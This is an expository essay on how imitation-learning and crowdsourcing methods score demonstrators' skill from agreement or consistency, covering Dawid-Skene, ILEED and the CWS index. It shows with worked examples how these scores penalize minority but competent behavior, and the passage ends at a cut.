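# Skill Estimates Based on Agreement and Consistency, and How They Favor Majority Behavior

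## Scoring demonstrators when the right behavior is unknown

In imitation learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns a task from recordings of others doing it. The people or programs recorded are called demonstrators. They differ in ability, and often nobody has marked which recordings are good. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate each demonstrator's skill from behavior alone. This skill estimate is a number that determines how much the demonstrator's behavior counts in learning. It can be based on how closely the demonstrator's behavior resembles everyone else's, or on how consistent it is from one occasion to the next. Either method can identify careless demonstrators, but it can also give a low score to a skilled one who does the task in an unusual way.

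Suppose ten people each steer a robot across a room with an obstacle in the middle. Seven pass it on the left and three on the right. All ten drive competently, and none touches the obstacle. The learning system has the ten recordings, each labeled with the driver's name, but nothing in the data marks a run as good or bad. The count alone doesn't show whether the three are less skilled, because the same split could arise if the right side were worse and weaker drivers chose it, or if both sides were equally good and people simply had different habits. A method that scores drivers by how closely their runs resemble the other runs will still give the three lower scores.

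The simplest way to learn from the ten is behavioral cloning, which counts every demonstrator equally and trains a policy to predict what they did. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A policy cloned from these recordings would go left 70% of the time and right 30%, and the robot would get through either way. Many cloned policies, though, output one steering direction instead of a set of probabilities, and they can fail badly here. *Learning Navigation from Multimodal Demonstrations with Geometric Candidate Modes* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the cloning loss as the average squared distance between the policy's action and the demonstrator's. The mean of the demonstrated actions minimizes that loss. If seven people steer 30 degrees left and three steer 30 degrees right, the mean is 12 degrees left, which may well point into the obstacle.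 *Manipulate by Seeing* (2023) describes a physical version of this test. A robot had to push a block past an obstacle after training on 100 demonstrations, half going left and half going right, and the cloned policy pushed the block straight ahead. Averaging sound demonstrations caused the failure, and a policy that gives each action its own probability can avoid it without anyone having to judge who was skilled.

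Counting everyone equally does more harm when some of the demonstrators are bad. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, point out that large datasets come from crowds. One robotics collection, RoboTurk, has recordings from 54 people. Standard methods absorb the weaknesses of the worst contributors along with the strengths of the best. Their example is a program that learns chess from a big archive of games, with the players' names but no ratings. Some of the players are grandmasters and some are novices, and a program that could work out which were which would take the grandmasters' moves seriously and might ignore the novices'. (Their own method, ILEED, learns a policy and the players' expertise together.)

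### Scoring by agreement

An agreement-based estimate of skill rises as a demonstrator's behavior more closely resembles that of others, or a consensus inferred from them. Without an answer key, nobody can grade answers directly. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) wanted each observer's error rate from patient records but did not have the patient's true response. They iteratively estimated the true responses and the error rates together.

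Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, describe the loop and fit the same kind of model to chest X-rays. Three experienced readers had examined films of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, and had recorded whether each man had pleural thickening, a scarring of the lining around the lungs. Nobody knew the true answer for any of the men. With their counts, the loop runs like this:

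1. Guess the answers. The first guess is the majority opinion. At least two readers saw thickening in 76 men, so the guess is that those 76 have it and the other 1,616 do not.
2. Score each person against the guess. Reader 2 missed 19 of the 76, while reader 1 missed 11 and reader 3 missed 12. Reader 2 also reported thickening in 59 of the 1,616, against 23 for reader 1 and 21 for reader 3.
3. Reweight. Replace the yes-or-no guess for each man with a probability that leans more on the better scorers. With the scores from step 2, a man in whom only reader 1 saw thickening has about an 11% chance of having it. If only reader 2 saw it, the chance is about 2%.
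4. Repeat. Score the readers against the new probabilities, recompute the probabilities, and stop when the numbers settle.

Walter and Irwig's own calculation, which also started from the majority opinion, settled after three iterations. It estimated that reader 2 missed 36% of cases, against 24% and 25% for the others. They wrote that reader 2 might be less accurate or might be using different diagnostic strategies. The figures would also fit if readers 1 and 3 tended to make the same mistakes.

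How much more should a better scorer count? There is an exact answer for a choice between two options, under some strong conditions. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, take it from work by Nitzan and Paroush in 1982. Suppose that people err independently of one another, that both answers are equally likely beforehand, and that each person has a known probability p of being right. Then a weighted vote makes the fewest errors, and each person's weight is the log-odds of their being right:

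weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

A person who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20. A person who is right 60% of the time gets about 0.41, and five such people together get 2.03. The more accurate person therefore narrowly outvotes the five when they all give the opposite answer, and will be right in about 54% of such cases. A sixth such opponent would reverse the result. Someone who is right half the time gets zero. Someone who is right 30% of the time gets −0.85, and a negative weight counts a person's vote toward the answer they rejected.

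When accuracies are known, a lone expert can beat a crowd. When they are unknown, the loop replaces p with the rate at which a person agrees with the current guess, and the first guess is usually the majority's. Li and Yu (2014), in *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing*, make the link to voting explicit with a method that alternates between taking a weighted vote and rescoring the voters. They object that a plain majority vote "does not distinguish a spammer from a diligent worker." Weighting fixes that, provided the majority is right often enough at the start for the scores to reflect accuracy.

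The loop also needs two assumptions that can't be learned from the data. The first is that each item has a single true answer. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, whose software fits the Dawid–Skene model, aim to infer that answer only to the extent that it makes sense to speak of one. The second is that people do better than chance. With two possible answers, flipping every inferred answer and relabeling the accurate people as inaccurate fits the data exactly as well. By default, the software makes the flipped solution less likely by adding, for each person and each possible true answer, roughly the equivalent of eight imaginary earlier ratings, 60% of them correct.

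The same loop is now used for language models, which developers train partly on people's choices between pairs of responses. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each pair has one correct preference and that each annotator reports it with some fixed reliability. Suppose an annotator with an estimated reliability of 0.7 prefers response A, while the model in training gives that preference only a 20% chance of being correct. The formula then gives the annotator's label a 37% chance of being correct, and the next training step puts weight 0.37 on A and 0.63 on the other response. The annotator's new reliability estimate is the average of these chances over all their labels. An annotator who keeps disagreeing with the emerging consensus therefore gets a lower reliability estimate and has less influence on the later consensus. Still, the method raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2,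 a benchmark that compares models' responses, by up to 7.0 percentage points.

A low score can also result from too little data. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) reports reliability scores for the annotators of MultiPref, a dataset of such choices. The mean was 0.646, and most scores fell between 0.5 and 0.8, with a long tail below 0.4. Most annotators in the tail had labeled too few examples for a stable estimate.

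### Scoring by consistency

A consistency-based estimate rises as a demonstrator acts alike in situations the model treats as alike. The usual tool is a formula for noisy choice, which Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, credit in its economic form to Luce (1959). The probability that a person picks action a is

P(a) proportional to exp(β × value of a)

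The value of an action is how good it is according to the learner's model. The precision parameter β, which researchers often call rationality, describes how reliably a person picks the option with the higher value. A person with a β of 0 chooses at random, and as β grows without limit, the person always takes the best option (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022, *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*). If two options differ in value by one unit, a person with β = 1 picks the better one 73% of the time, and a person with β = 3 picks it 95% of the time.

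The noisy-choice formula can also be used to estimate skill, by counting how often someone picks the higher-valued option and solving for β. When the values of two options differ by one unit, β = ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is now the share of choices that went to the higher-valued option. This is the same expression as the voting weight. The agreement loop compares a person with a guessed consensus, and the noisy-choice formula compares them with a table of values, but both give the same score for the same rate of mismatch.

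Beliaev and Pedarsani estimate a separate β for each demonstrator while learning one reward function (a rule that assigns values) for the whole group. Each person's influence on the shared reward is proportional to their β, so an erratic demonstrator has little effect on it. They also distinguish precision from accuracy. In their model, a person who consistently pursues a slightly wrong goal has a high β and a bias in their own reward.

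It is also impossible to estimate β from behavior without first fixing the values. Only the product of β and value enters the formula, so doubling every value and halving β leaves every probability unchanged. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that estimating β requires a calibration reward, meaning a task where the values are known. Ghosal and colleagues told people what to aim for, watched how well they did it, and fitted β to the result. The ten robot drivers were not given a calibration task like this.

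If the values are wrong or incomplete, the error ends up in the estimate of β. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) makes a related criticism of the common practice of fixing one β for all feedback, which in effect treats every departure from the model's values as random noise rather than systematic error.

### Shared and differing targets

Whether it is right to discount an unusual demonstrator depends on their target, meaning what they are trying to do. *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer, 2012) describes a view of voting in which there is a "correct" outcome, each vote is a noisy perception of it, and a good voting rule finds the outcome that best explains the votes. This view applies to demonstrators who share a target, because their departures from that target are mistakes and discounting them removes noise.

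When people have different targets, the model does not fit them, because there is no single outcome they are all trying to perceive. Applied to them, the same arithmetic is majoritarian aggregation, which settles a difference between targets in favor of the larger group, and nothing in the output shows that this has happened. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of how language researchers handle disagreement among annotators, makes this point about Dawid and Skene's model and its descendants. These models allow only one hidden label per item, so they treat any disagreement as annotator unreliability, even when the item is open to two readings.

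In the obstacle case, if the target is to get past the obstacle safely, all ten drivers share it, and the three in the minority have not departed from it. If the target also includes which side to pass on, there are two targets. Either way, giving those three lower scores removes no noise.

Demonstrators can score low for very different reasons. Suppose the learner's model values the left passage one unit above the right, because most people go left, and three more drivers make ten runs each. The first is careless and picks a side without looking, going left five times and right five times. The second goes right all ten times, following a minority strategy, which is a coherent way of doing the task that fewer demonstrators use. The third also goes left five times and right five times, but chooses the right whenever the robot is carrying something fragile, because the floor on the left is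 uneven. The recordings do not include the load. This driver has complex preferences, meaning preferences that depend on features, circumstances or trade-offs missing from the learner's model. The best-fitting β, which cannot go below zero, is zero for all three drivers.

Skill estimates are meant to discount demonstrators like the careless driver, and carelessness is common enough to justify them. Xu and Jurgens cite a study of four language tasks in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time. But the low score is a mistake for the driver who always goes right. Walter and Irwig warned of this kind of mistake in 1988, writing that observers who agree least with the majority are "not necessarily any less accurate" and may be applying different criteria. This driver went right on all ten runs, which is unlikely to be carelessness, and an estimate based on consistency alone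 would detect that. It would not help the driver with the fragile loads, who chose left and right equally often, as the careless driver did, because the data don't include the loads that would explain those choices.

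## Why agreement can indicate skill

The driver who always goes right gets a low score by mistake. Even so, there is a good argument for treating agreement as a sign of skill, and on many tasks it works. The argument goes back to the French mathematician Condorcet, who wrote about juries in 1785. Suppose several judges answer a yes-or-no question. Each is right with the same probability p, which is above one half, and they err independently, so one judge's mistake does not make another's more likely. A majority of three judges is then right with probability

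p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The first term is the chance that all three are right, and the second is the chance that exactly two are. If each judge is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 64.8% of the time, a majority of eleven about 75%, and a majority of 101 about 98%. This improvement depends on both conditions. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time, and adding more judges lowers that figure further. If 100 of the 101 judges copy the other one, the majority is right 60% of the time, the same as that judge alone.

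Condorcet's result is about the group's answer, but it also implies that agreement with the majority can indicate an individual's skill. Suppose the majority is right 98% of the time, and two newcomers answer the same questions independently. A newcomer who is right 80% of the time will agree with the majority on about 79% of questions, and one who is right 60% of the time will agree on about 60%. Their rates of agreement are close to their accuracies and can be computed without knowing the true answers.

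Medical diagnosis shows one reason to want such scores. In *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015) combined the independent judgments of several radiologists on the same mammograms. The combined decisions caught more cancers and raised fewer false alarms than single radiologists did. But *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs*, a study of lower-back images, reports that when readers differ a lot in skill, pooling their decisions does worse than the best reader alone. It therefore helps to know who the best reader is.

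### Similarity to other people

The comparison does not need a majority that is nearly always right. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, start from a single pair of people. Two people who answer a yes-or-no question agree when both are right or both are wrong. If one has accuracy pᵢ, the other has accuracy p, and they err independently, then

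expected agreement = pᵢ × p + (1 − pᵢ) × (1 − p)

Now compare two people, i and j, with the same third person, whose accuracy is p. Subtracting one expected agreement from the other gives

difference in agreement = (pⱼ − pᵢ) × (2p − 1)

If p is above 0.5, the second bracket is positive, and the more accurate of the two people agrees with the third more often. When p is 0.7, someone who is right 90% of the time agrees with the third person on 66% of questions, and someone who is right 60% of the time agrees on 54%. When p is 0.5, everyone agrees with the third person on half the questions, whatever their skill. When p is 0.3, the order reverses, and the more accurate person agrees on 34% of questions while the less accurate one agrees on 46%.

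We may not know whether a particular third person does better than chance, so Kurvers and colleagues average each person's agreement with everyone else in the group. The formula stays the same, except that the average accuracy of the remaining people replaces p and the result is multiplied by (N − 2)/(N − 1), where N is the group size. This factor is 1/2 for three people and approaches one as the group grows. The method ranks people correctly on average as long as the others are right more than half the time. As with Dawid and Skene's model, we need outside knowledge to tell whether that condition holds.

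The formula also assumes independent errors and a very large number of decisions. Kurvers and colleagues relaxed both assumptions in simulations. They drew groups of ten people, had each make 10, 25 or 100 decisions, and let nine follow an "opinion leader" to varying degrees. When average accuracy was above 0.5, similarity and accuracy rose together in every setting except the most extreme one, which combined few decisions with as much following as possible.

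Then they went to real decisions. For each person they computed the average rate of agreement with the others, and separately the person's accuracy.

| Task | People | Cases | Decisions | Rank correlation between similarity and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer on mammograms | 101 radiologists | 155 | 15,655 | 0.56 |
| Melanoma on skin images | 40 dermatologists | 108 | 4,320 | 0.83 |
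| Geopolitical events | 90 forecasters | 94 | 8,460 | 0.84 |
| Which of two cities is larger | 99 people | 1,000 | 99,000 | 0.84 |

In all four cases, the correct answers did not depend on the participants' judgments. Mammograms were checked against whether the woman was diagnosed with cancer within twelve months or stayed free of it for two years, skin images against a panel's examination of the tissue, and forecasts against what happened. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that similarity puts everyone in the right order. If both quantities roughly follow bell curves, similarity puts two randomly chosen people in the wrong order about 18% of the time at a correlation of 0.84, and about 30% of the time at 0.56. The score is therefore useful for picking out a good group of radiologists but unreliable for judging an individual one.

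Kurvers and colleagues selected people by how similar their decisions were to other people's on one set of cases, then measured their accuracy on other cases. About 20 to 30 decisions per person were enough to find reliably better performers, and the same approach found reliably worse ones.

The good performers resembled one another, but the poor performers did not. This pattern is the main reason to treat agreement as a sign of skill. When people err independently, competent people agree because they tend to be right, and incompetent people have nothing in common to the same degree.

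However, the link between similarity and accuracy held only for cases in which the majority was right. The method therefore identifies people who are usually right but misses unusual experts who are right when most people are wrong. Kurvers and colleagues add that the link can fail when some subgroups' decisions are more strongly correlated than others', although they saw no sign of this in their four datasets.

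Agreement between diagnoses also differs from agreement between demonstrations. Kurvers and colleagues borrow a distinction between agreeing "in fact", on the decision, and agreeing "in principle", on what information matters and how to weigh it, but they measured only the first. A dermatologist who reaches the right diagnosis by unusual reasoning therefore doesn't get a lower score. A robot driver's demonstration records each action, so an unusual but successful method counts as disagreement at every step where it differs.

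### Distance from other people

Many tasks call for a number or a ranking instead of a yes or no. Meir, Amir and colleagues (2019), in *General-Domain Truth Discovery via Average Proximity*, prove a more general theorem, which they call the Anna Karenina principle after the first line of Tolstoy's novel. Good workers are all alike, and each bad worker is bad in their own way. The theorem states that

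expected distance from others = own error + average error − 2⟨own bias, average bias⟩

In one of their datasets, people estimate the heights of buildings from pictures. The distance between two people is the squared difference between their estimates, averaged over the buildings. A person's own error is the expected squared difference between their estimates and the true heights. The average error is this error averaged over the population, so it adds the same amount to everyone's distance and cannot change the ranking. Bias is the part of a person's error that does not average out. Someone who tends to guess 4 meters too high for a certain building has a bias of +4 there, and the average bias is the population's tendency to guess too high or too low for that building. The angle brackets mean multiplying the two biases for each building and averaging the products. The result is positive when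 the person tends to err in the same direction as the group.

The proof starts by writing each estimate as the truth plus an error. Subtracting one person's estimate from another's cancels the truth and leaves the difference between their errors. The square of that difference is the first error squared, plus the second error squared, minus twice their product. If the random parts of the errors are independent, the expected product is the product of the biases. Averaging over all the other people gives the theorem.

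If people's biases average to zero across the population, the last term disappears. A person's expected distance from the others is then their own error plus a constant, and half the average distance between pairs of people estimates that constant. Subtracting it leaves the person's own error, so distance can measure skill without using any true answers.

Suppose the average error is 25 square meters. If people have no bias on average, a person whose own error is 9 has an expected distance of 34, and a person whose own error is 20 has an expected distance of 45, so the better estimator has the smaller distance. Now suppose that people on average guess 4 meters too high for every building. The first person has no bias, so their distance is still 34. The second person shares the group's bias, which accounts for 16 of their 20 square meters of error. Their distance is 20 + 25 − 2 × 4 × 4 = 13,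 so they now look much better than the first person despite having more than twice the error.

Meir and colleagues show that, even when nothing is known about bias, a person whose error is more than nine times the average always has a larger expected distance than a person whose error is below average. They also show that no stronger guarantee of this kind is possible. So even in the worst case, agreement identifies very poor performers, but it may rank everyone else incorrectly.

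Questions with several possible answers are kinder to the method. Take two independent judges who are each right 60% of the time. On a yes-or-no question, they are both right 36% of the time and both wrong 16% of the time, so when they agree they are right in 69% of cases. With five options and mistakes spread evenly over the four wrong ones, they still share the right answer 36% of the time but share a wrong one only 4% of the time. Now their agreement is right in 90% of cases. Meir and colleagues express this with a number θ, the chance that two people who are both wrong pick the same wrong answer. Expected distance rises with a person's error as long as

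(1 + θ) × average error rate < 1

For yes-or-no questions, θ is 1 and average accuracy must be above 50%, which is the condition from Kurvers and colleagues. With five options and evenly spread mistakes, θ is 1/4 and average accuracy only has to be above 20%. But if everyone who is wrong gives the same wrong answer, θ is 1 and average accuracy must again be above 50%, however many options there are.

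Meir and colleagues use the theorem to estimate each person's error from their distance and weight people accordingly. They measure the method's success on a scale from counting everyone equally (0%) to weighting everyone by their true error (100%). The simple version closed 65% of that gap on an image-labeling task with two categories, between 2% and 14% on four sets of predictions about events, and less than 2% on a task with pictures of dots. The estimated weights almost always helped, but the amount depended heavily on the task.

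The paper acknowledges the "obvious shortcoming" that a group of people who submit similar answers can raise their own weights. The concern there is deliberate coordination, but the theorem does not depend on motives. A group large enough to shift the average bias in its own direction shortens its members' distances, whether they are colluding, making the same honest mistake or following the same habit.

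*Efficient Online Crowdsourcing with Complex Annotations* (Meir, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea for Meta, which needs to decide when an item has enough labels. The system uses a small number of audited answers, when they are available, to estimate how similarity translates into accuracy. It also scores a worker separately for each kind of label they report, because a single overall score can hide differences between workers. If one worker always recognizes A and guesses on B, and another does the reverse, both are right 75% of the time and have the same average similarity. On one dataset, the method matched the accuracy of a baseline that chose the number of labels at random, while using 81% as many labels.

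### Learning a policy and skill scores together

Label-based methods rely on people answering the same questions. Two people steering a robot arm may never bring it into exactly the same position, so there may be no pairs of actions to compare. ILEED, a method Beliaev and colleagues proposed in 2022, instead compares each demonstrator with a policy learned from all of them.

Each demonstrator has a skill score ρ between 0 and 1. If there are K possible actions and the good policy gives action a the probability π(a), then ILEED assumes that the demonstrator takes action a with probability

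ρπ(a) + (1 − ρ)/K

It is as if the demonstrator followed the good policy a fraction ρ of the time and otherwise picked one of the K actions uniformly at random. Suppose there are five actions and the policy gives one of them a probability of 0.8. A demonstrator with a score of ρ = 0.9 takes that action with probability 0.74, and one with a score of 0.2 takes it with probability 0.32. An action that the policy never takes has a probability of 0.02 for the first demonstrator and 0.16 for the second, so each such action in someone's recordings is eight times as likely under the low score.

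For continuous actions, such as steering angles and arm movements, the policy is a mixture of bell curves, each centered on a good action. ILEED divides the variance of every curve by the skill score ρ and leaves the centers unchanged. A score of 0.5 doubles the variance, and a score close to zero makes the demonstrator nearly random. In both versions, less skill means more scatter around the shared policy, so ILEED can only represent a demonstrator who consistently does something else as a noisy follower of that policy.

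The score can also vary with the situation. ILEED describes each situation by a short list of numbers for the skills it requires, and each demonstrator by a matching list for their ability in those skills. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. As *A Survey of Imitation Learning* (2023) explains, this lets the learner combine the strengths that different demonstrators have in different situations.

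Nobody gives ILEED the good policy or the scores. It starts with rough guesses for both, computes the probability of every recorded action, and adjusts everything a little in whatever direction makes the recordings more probable. It then repeats the process many times. The formula determines what each adjustment does:

- A demonstrator's score goes up when the current policy gives their action a probability above 1/K, and down when it gives less. This makes ρ an agreement-based estimate, with the policy as the inferred consensus.
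- An action pulls on the policy in proportion to the chance that it came from the policy and not from blind picking. In the example with five actions, that chance is 97% for the demonstrator with a score of 0.9 and 50% for the one with 0.2.

With every score set to 1, ILEED becomes behavioral cloning. When the scores can vary, more than one explanation can fit the same recordings. For example, if everyone goes left 90% of the time, a policy that goes left 90% of the time with perfect demonstrators fits exactly as well as a policy that always goes left with demonstrators who score 0.8. Beliaev and colleagues prove that the right policy is the only best fit under certain conditions, including that the learner already has the correct description of each situation's demands.

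### How well ILEED worked

The first tests used gridworlds, simulated mazes in which a program moves from square to square. Beliaev and colleagues trained a program to do each task well, then made ten demonstrators by replacing some of its actions with random ones. In the hardest mix, one demonstrator followed the trained program 99% of the time and the other nine followed it 1% of the time. The reward for reaching the goal gave a known standard of success. In a maze called Obstacles, where a collision ends the run with a large penalty, ILEED's policy averaged a reward of 0.91, compared with 0.18 for the cloned policy and 0.95 for the trained program.

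ILEED's success with one expert and nine novices is impressive, but the novices acted at random, so they did not agree with each other. Counting agreement between pairs would have revealed almost nothing, because someone who picks blindly among K actions matches the expert one time in K and matches another blind picker just as often. ILEED succeeded because the expert's actions were predictable from the situation and the novices' were not. To make the recordings as probable as possible, it had to fit the policy to the expert, the only demonstrator it could fit, and give the other nine low scores. Nine demonstrators with the same bad habit would have been just as predictable as the expert, and would have supplied nine times as many recordings. In *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the poor actions came from a single half-trained program instead, and ILEED did about as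 well as plain cloning.

Identifying the expert also probably doesn't explain ILEED's whole lead over cloning in Obstacles. When all ten demonstrators followed the program 99% of the time, there were no poor demonstrators to discount, yet ILEED earned 0.94 and cloning 0.63. In the Lava maze, where the program has to get through a narrow gap, both methods earned 0.95 with every mix of demonstrators. In the Unlock maze, ILEED earned 0.57 and cloning 0.15 when one demonstrator in ten was good, but the two were level when skill was spread evenly from low to high.

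Another simulation gives better evidence that it is useful to know which demonstrator did what. The task was three mazes in a row. Each of three demonstrators was an expert in one maze and acted almost at random in the other two. ILEED's average reward was 0.70, compared with 0.44 for the best demonstrator and 0.10 for cloning. ILEED's reward fell to 0.10 without the demonstrators' identities, and to 0.19 with a single score for each demonstrator. When all three demonstrators were good at all three mazes, ILEED earned 0.89, slightly less than the best demonstrator's 0.94.

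### Human demonstrators

People do not make random mistakes, so the tests on human data matter more. In the Square task from Robomimic, a robotics collection, a robot arm has to pick up a square nut and place it on a rod. Six operators each recorded 50 demonstrations, and the collection rates two of the operators "worse", two "okay" and two "better". Every attempt by the trained robot either succeeds or fails, so this test also had a known standard. Beliaev and colleagues compared ILEED with a version of cloning that keeps a memory of recent steps.

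| Demonstrators in the data | Cloning, % success | ILEED, % success |
|---|---|---|
| Worse | 39.3 | 46.7 |
| Okay | 45.3 | 53.3 |
| Better | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Worse and okay | 55.3 | 59.3 |
| Worse and better | 73.3 | 77.3 |
| Okay and better | 74.0 | 77.3 |
| All six | 78.0 | 78.0 |
| Mean | 61.6 | 66.4 |

ILEED scored 4.8 points higher on average, but the pattern of gains is odd for a method meant to separate good demonstrators from bad ones. The gains were 6.7 to 8 points when the data came from two people of the same grade and 3 to 4 points when two grades were mixed. There was no gain on the full dataset, which had the widest range of skill. The mixed sets were also bigger, which may have left less room for improvement. Still, the results show only that ILEED can help with human data, not that it does so by giving less weight to weaker demonstrators.

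Adding data from the two worst operators to data from the two best raised the success rate of plain cloning from 66.0% to 73.3%. Unlike the random demonstrators in the gridworlds, the weaker operators were doing the task, only less well.

Beliaev and colleagues checked ILEED's scores against the ratings of chess players. They took king-and-pawn endgames from an online archive of about 10 million games, whose players had ratings from 1,000 to 2,000. They divided the data into five bins by rating and treated each bin as one demonstrator. ILEED did not see the ratings, but its scores rose from the weakest bin to the strongest: 0.9207, 0.9274, 0.9298, 0.9328 and 0.9329.

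The order is right, and chance would produce it only once in 120 tries. The top two bins are practically tied, however. Each bin also pools so many players that their individual styles average out, so the test shows that ILEED can rank large groups by strength but doesn't show whether it would correctly rank a strong player with an unusual style. The learned policy was also somewhat better than cloning. By the chess program Stockfish's evaluation, it lost the equivalent of 3.27 pawns per move, against 4.00 for cloning and 12.30 for random moves. All three results are terrible, which the researchers expected because the learner had to pick up chess without the rules.

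Beliaev and colleagues acknowledge several limits of the method. It depends on a good description of each situation, which is hard to learn if the demonstrators have not explored widely. They had not examined how the scores relate to true skill when skill varies from one situation to another. The method also uses a single number per situation, which is a simple model of how people fall short. They suggest that later work should consider kinds of poor performance "beyond noisy action distributions." Two of them, Beliaev and Pedarsani, did so in 2024. They wrote that ILEED assumes that demonstrators are noisy approximations of experts, and found that it does worse when the demonstrators' errors are systematic.

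## Why consistency can indicate skill

The alternative to scoring people by agreement is to check whether one person's repeated choices are consistent with each other, which requires no majority. Psychologists were debating the two approaches long before anyone used either to train robots.

In *Expert Judgment* (1974), the psychologist Hillel Einhorn wrote that experts should judge the same case the same way on different occasions and should agree with one another. David Weiss and James Shanteau kept the first condition and rejected the second. In *Empirical Assessment of Expertise* (2003), they proposed their own measure for work that has no answer key, such as grading students or sentencing offenders. They argued against requiring agreement in *The Vice of Consensus and the Virtue of Consistency* (2004). Weiss, Brennan and colleagues summarize the objection in *Criteria for performance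 evaluation* (2009), writing that people may agree on poor answers.

### The CWS index

Weiss and Shanteau compare a judge to a measuring instrument. A good thermometer gives different readings at different temperatures and the same reading whenever the temperature is the same. Their index, called CWS after Cochran, Weiss and Shanteau, combines the two properties:

CWS = discrimination / inconsistency

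Suppose four doctors rate the risk of three patients from 0 to 100. The patients' true risks are low, medium and high, in that order, and each doctor unknowingly rates each patient twice.

| Doctor | Low-risk patient | Medium-risk patient | High-risk patient | Discrimination | Inconsistency | CWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 15, 25 | 45, 55 | 75, 85 | 1,800 | 50 | 36 |
| Erratic | 5, 35 | 35, 65 | 65, 95 | 1,800 | 450 | 4 |
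| Flat | 49, 51 | 49, 51 | 49, 51 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Reversed | 75, 85 | 45, 55 | 15, 25 | 1,800 | 50 | 36 |

Discrimination is the variance of the patients' average ratings, multiplied by the number of ratings per patient. The steady doctor's averages are 20, 50 and 80, which have a variance of 900. With two ratings per patient, discrimination is 1,800. Inconsistency is the variance between the two ratings of the same patient, averaged over the patients. The flat doctor is the most consistent of the four but gets zero, because giving everyone the same rating takes no skill.

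The obvious objection to the index is that the reversed doctor scores as well as the steady one despite judging the patients exactly backwards. Larrick and Feiler raise a similar objection in *Expertise in Decision Making* with the example of an astrologer, who can reason consistently and even eloquently without predicting anything. Weiss and Shanteau reply that a high score is necessary for expertise but not sufficient. They also concede that someone who consistently responds to an irrelevant feature can score high, so whoever uses the index has to know the field well enough to measure the right thing.

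I think the reply is fair, but it limits what the index can do. The index distinguishes erratic doctors from consistent ones, but not a doctor who is consistently right from one who consistently gives the reverse of the right answer. This limitation is useful when a task has more than one good solution, because a driver who passes every obstacle on the right doesn't get a lower score for being in the minority.

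### How well the index tracks skill

Researchers have used discrimination and consistency to measure expertise in many fields, and Lee (2012) lists livestock judging, auditing, hiring and medical assessment among them. In a study of simulated air traffic control described by Weiss and colleagues, CWS fell as the number of planes increased. It also kept rising during training after the counts of accidents and other errors had stopped improving. Because CWS responds to difficulty and practice in this way, it probably reflects some aspect of skill.

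Weiss and colleagues wanted a more direct check, so they chose two tasks with known right answers. In one, 20 students added and multiplied pairs of numbers in their heads under time pressure, and saw every problem twice. In the other, 12 experienced golfers putted toward a target from nine starting points. For the golfers, the index used only the distance the ball traveled, not its direction or the distance to the target.

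The index separated the best students from the worst well. When adding a two-digit number to a three-digit one, one of the best students scored 41.05 and one of the worst scored 1.00. A score of 1.00 means the student's answers to different problems varied no more than one would expect from the scatter between two attempts at the same problem.

Weiss and colleagues compared CWS with actual accuracy as ways to rank everyone. They also tried a consensus score, which measured how far each person's responses were from the group's average.

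| Task | People | Rank correlation of CWS with accuracy | Rank correlation of consensus with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental arithmetic | 20 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Putting | 12 | 0.68 | 0.89 |

Consensus did better than CWS on both tasks, although the study's lead author had written against consensus. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, CWS puts two randomly chosen students in the wrong order about a third of the time, and consensus about a quarter of the time. The groups were small, so the exact figures are uncertain.

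Still, these tasks favored consensus. All the students were trying to find the same sum and all the golfers were aiming at the same mark, so the group's average was a good stand-in for the right answer. Consistency should work better than consensus when people share a mistake or have different targets, but the study tested neither situation. It does show that a person's own responses contain a moderate amount of information about their skill, even without comparison to anyone else's.

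### Consistent choices and wealth

CWS requires people to face the same case more than once. Economists have a test that works even when no choice repeats exactly. Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) used it in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, an experiment with about 1,200 adults from a panel of Dutch households. Each person divided a budget between two accounts 25 times, knowing that only one account, picked at random, would pay out. The prices of the accounts changed each time.

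A cautious person and a daring one should divide the money differently, so no single division was right for everyone. The researchers instead checked whether one stable set of preferences could explain all of a person's choices. Suppose someone has a budget of 100. When a unit in account X costs 1 and a unit in account Y costs 2, they buy 20 of X and 40 of Y. After the prices swap, they buy 40 of X and 20 of Y. Each time they spend the full 100, even though the other combination would have cost only 80. The first choice implies that they prefer 20 of X and 40 of Y to the other combination, and the second implies the opposite.

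The consistency score depends on the size of such contradictions. It is the largest fraction of the budgets that can be used in the comparison without producing a contradiction. In this example it is 0.80, because each rejected combination cost 80% of the budget. Someone with no contradictions scores 1.

People who scored one standard deviation higher on consistency had 15% to 19% more household wealth, and the association held after the researchers controlled for income, education, and other factors. This suggests that the score measures an ability people also use outside the experiment, though it doesn't prove that consistent choices make people wealthier.

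This score is appealing for judging demonstrators because rare preferences don't lower it. Unlike the precision parameter β, it needs no table of values. It accepts any stable preferences, including some silly ones. A person who puts everything into the same account every time gets a perfect 1, even when the other account is cheaper and just as likely to pay. The discrimination requirement in CWS is meant to catch this kind of behavior.

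### Why predictable actions are easier to copy

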